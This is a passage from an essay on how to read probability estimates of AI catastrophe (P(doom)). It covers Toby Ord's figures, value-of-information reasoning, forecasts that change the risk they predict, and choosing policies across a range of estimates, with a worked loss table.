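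It is also unclear which disasters the estimate covers. Ord counts permanent collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* lists five kinds of danger that "unaligned AI" might include, among them systems that make terrible mistakes while trying to obey, systems that faithfully serve a malicious owner, and systems that make nuclear war more likely. Ord discusses two further threats, deliberate misuse and a slow slide into an AI-controlled future, but gives no separate figure for either. If he left them out of the one in ten, his total for AI risk should be higher.

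Other people's figures are just as hard to interpret. One writer has met people who think AI might kill 99.999% of humanity but put their P(doom) near zero, because they expect it to keep a few thousand people alive. Another reports that people who put extinction at 20% and an AI takeover at 50% gave a P(doom) of about 45%, which a listener could mistake for the chance of extinction. *Stop talking about p(doom)* recommends abandoning the term.

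### A coin toss or two possible worlds

Even when people agree on which event they are estimating, a 50% estimate can describe different states of mind. Alexander gives 50% for heads on a fair coin, on a coin biased in an unknown direction, and on a hidden process whose two outcomes someone has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. He thinks that a probability only has to express how likely the outcomes are relative to each other, and that anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports a number can ask.

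This second question matters for AI because two people can both put the risk at 50% for different reasons. One might think success depends on accidents nobody can foresee, so the risk stays at 50% however much people learn. The other might think alignment is either easy, with a 1% risk, or hard, with a 99% risk, and have no idea which. Christiano is closer to the second person, since he said his predictions depended mainly on how hard the problem would turn out to be.

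The difference affects the value of research. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 points, and a ban would certainly prevent it but mean a loss of 30. Without more information, both people should choose the ban. Now suppose a study could reveal whether alignment is easy or hard. The first person would learn nothing useful and still lose 30 points. The second would allow AI in the easy world, for an expected loss of 1, and ban it in the hard one, for a loss of 30. The average is 15.5, so the study would reduce the second person's expected loss by 14.5 points.

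The health economist who surveyed 42 readers in 2022 drew a similar lesson and recommended that funders spend much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. If the non-canonical argument is right, it might be impossible to find out before it is too late, because the two worlds could look alike until someone builds a dangerous system.

### Estimates that change the outcome

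A forecast of rain doesn't affect the weather. A forecast of AI catastrophe might lead governments to act, which would change the risk.

Suppose the risk is 40% if governments do nothing, and that for every ten points in a trusted estimate, they act to remove six points of risk. If an institute publishes an estimate of 40%, the risk will fall to 16%. If it then corrects its estimate to 16% before governments have acted, they will do less and the risk will be about 30%. Only an estimate of 25% matches the risk that remains after it is published, but publishing 40% leaves humanity safer because governments do more.

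In other cases no published estimate can be right. Suppose governments act only on estimates of 20% or more, and action cuts the risk from 30% to 5%. An estimate of 20% or more would then be too high, because governments would act and the risk would fall to 5%. Any lower estimate would be too low, because they would not act and the risk would stay at 30%. With forecasts of cooperation, more than one number can be right. If each of two countries will slow down only when it expects the other to, a trusted forecast of a 90% chance of a treaty might prove accurate, but so might a forecast of 10%.

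Most people's private estimates do not affect the risk itself. One participant in a discussion of P(doom) estimated that their own best and worst choices would change the risk by less than 0.01 percentage points. Estimates can affect the risk when government leaders state them or newspapers repeat them. A leader who says that rivals will never slow down gives those rivals a reason to keep racing. Some people give a low P(doom) because they trust humanity to be careful, and listeners may conclude that care is unnecessary.

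A comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrates the mistake with an asteroid. If people were certain to deflect any asteroid on a collision course, the chance of extinction would be close to 0%, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection programme for that reason.

The obvious remedy is to publish conditional estimates, such as a 40% risk without new laws and a 16% risk with them. Both can be correct whatever governments decide, but only one can be tested, and only once. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts such credences with probabilities that people can test by repetition, such as a coin's chance of landing heads. If humanity survives, pessimists and optimists can still disagree about whether the warning worked or was unnecessary.

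### Precise numbers, ranges and policies for many estimates

Alexander defends precise numbers partly by citing studies which found that superforecasters are more accurate when they use the extra digit, saying 23% instead of 20%, for example. Those studies used questions whose answers later became known, so they don't show that the second digit in a 2.6% risk of AI catastrophe means anything. The digit may still be useful for checking the arithmetic.

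Ord prefers to estimate in orders of magnitude. He says each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which puts the risk from unaligned AI between about 3% and 30%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds even this range surprisingly confident. Ord also argues that an estimate of one in 100 isn't far from his one in ten, because it wouldn't take much evidence to move from one to the other. Moving up to his figure would take evidence 11 times as likely if the catastrophe were going to happen as if it weren't.

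A range is enough for some decisions. The $10 billion rule is worth its cost at any risk above 0.2%, and all of Ord's range is above that. A ban that had the same effect but cost $1 trillion would be worth it only if the risk were at least 20%, and Ord's range includes values both above and below 20%.

McAleese gives another case in which rough numbers are enough. He guesses that delaying superintelligence by a year would lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point, while the extra year of exposure to asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers would add only 0.0001 points. He could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and delay would still lower the combined risk. The comparison is much closer once he includes dangers from other new technologies, which an aligned superintelligence might help to prevent.

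Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The commenter who questioned their confidence accepts this but asks for policies that also help if the risk is high. In an invented example, a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000 points. Safety testing is a loss of 0.1 points and removes a fifth of the risk, while a ban is a loss of 100 points and removes nine-tenths of it.

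| Policy | Expected loss if the risk is 0.1% | If it is 20% | If it is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 200 | 300 |
| Safety testing | 0.9 | 160.1 | 240.1 |
| Ban | 100.1 | 120 | 130 |

Safety testing beats doing nothing in every column, so it passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test. If the risk is 30%, though, its expected loss is 110 points higher than a ban's. A government could instead choose the policy that, at worst, falls the fewest points short of the best alternative. If it thinks the risk lies between 0.1% and 30%, that policy is the ban, which falls at most 99 points short. If it thinks the risk can't exceed 20%, safety testing is the better choice, because it falls at most 40 points short.
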